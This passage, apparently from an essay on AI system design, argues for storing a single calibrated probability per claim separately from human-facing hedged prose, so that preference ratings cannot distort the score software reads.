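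Keeping the channels separate also protects the confidence score from training on human preferences. If people rate only the rewritten prose, their dislike of hedges can't raise the score that software uses, although it could still teach the rewriting model to drop hedges. If the software stores the score with the claim, the score also remains available when a later summary loses the hedge.

For most systems that serve both people and software, it makes more sense to store one corrected probability for each claim than to make a separate estimate for each kind of reader. Software can read the probability directly, and the system can generate a hedge from it when a person needs to see the answer. Two independent estimates for the same claim can contradict each other, and neither reader would know which to trust. If a developer also wants to report how consistently the model answers, that figure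 should go in a separately named field so that no program mistakes it for the chance of being right.
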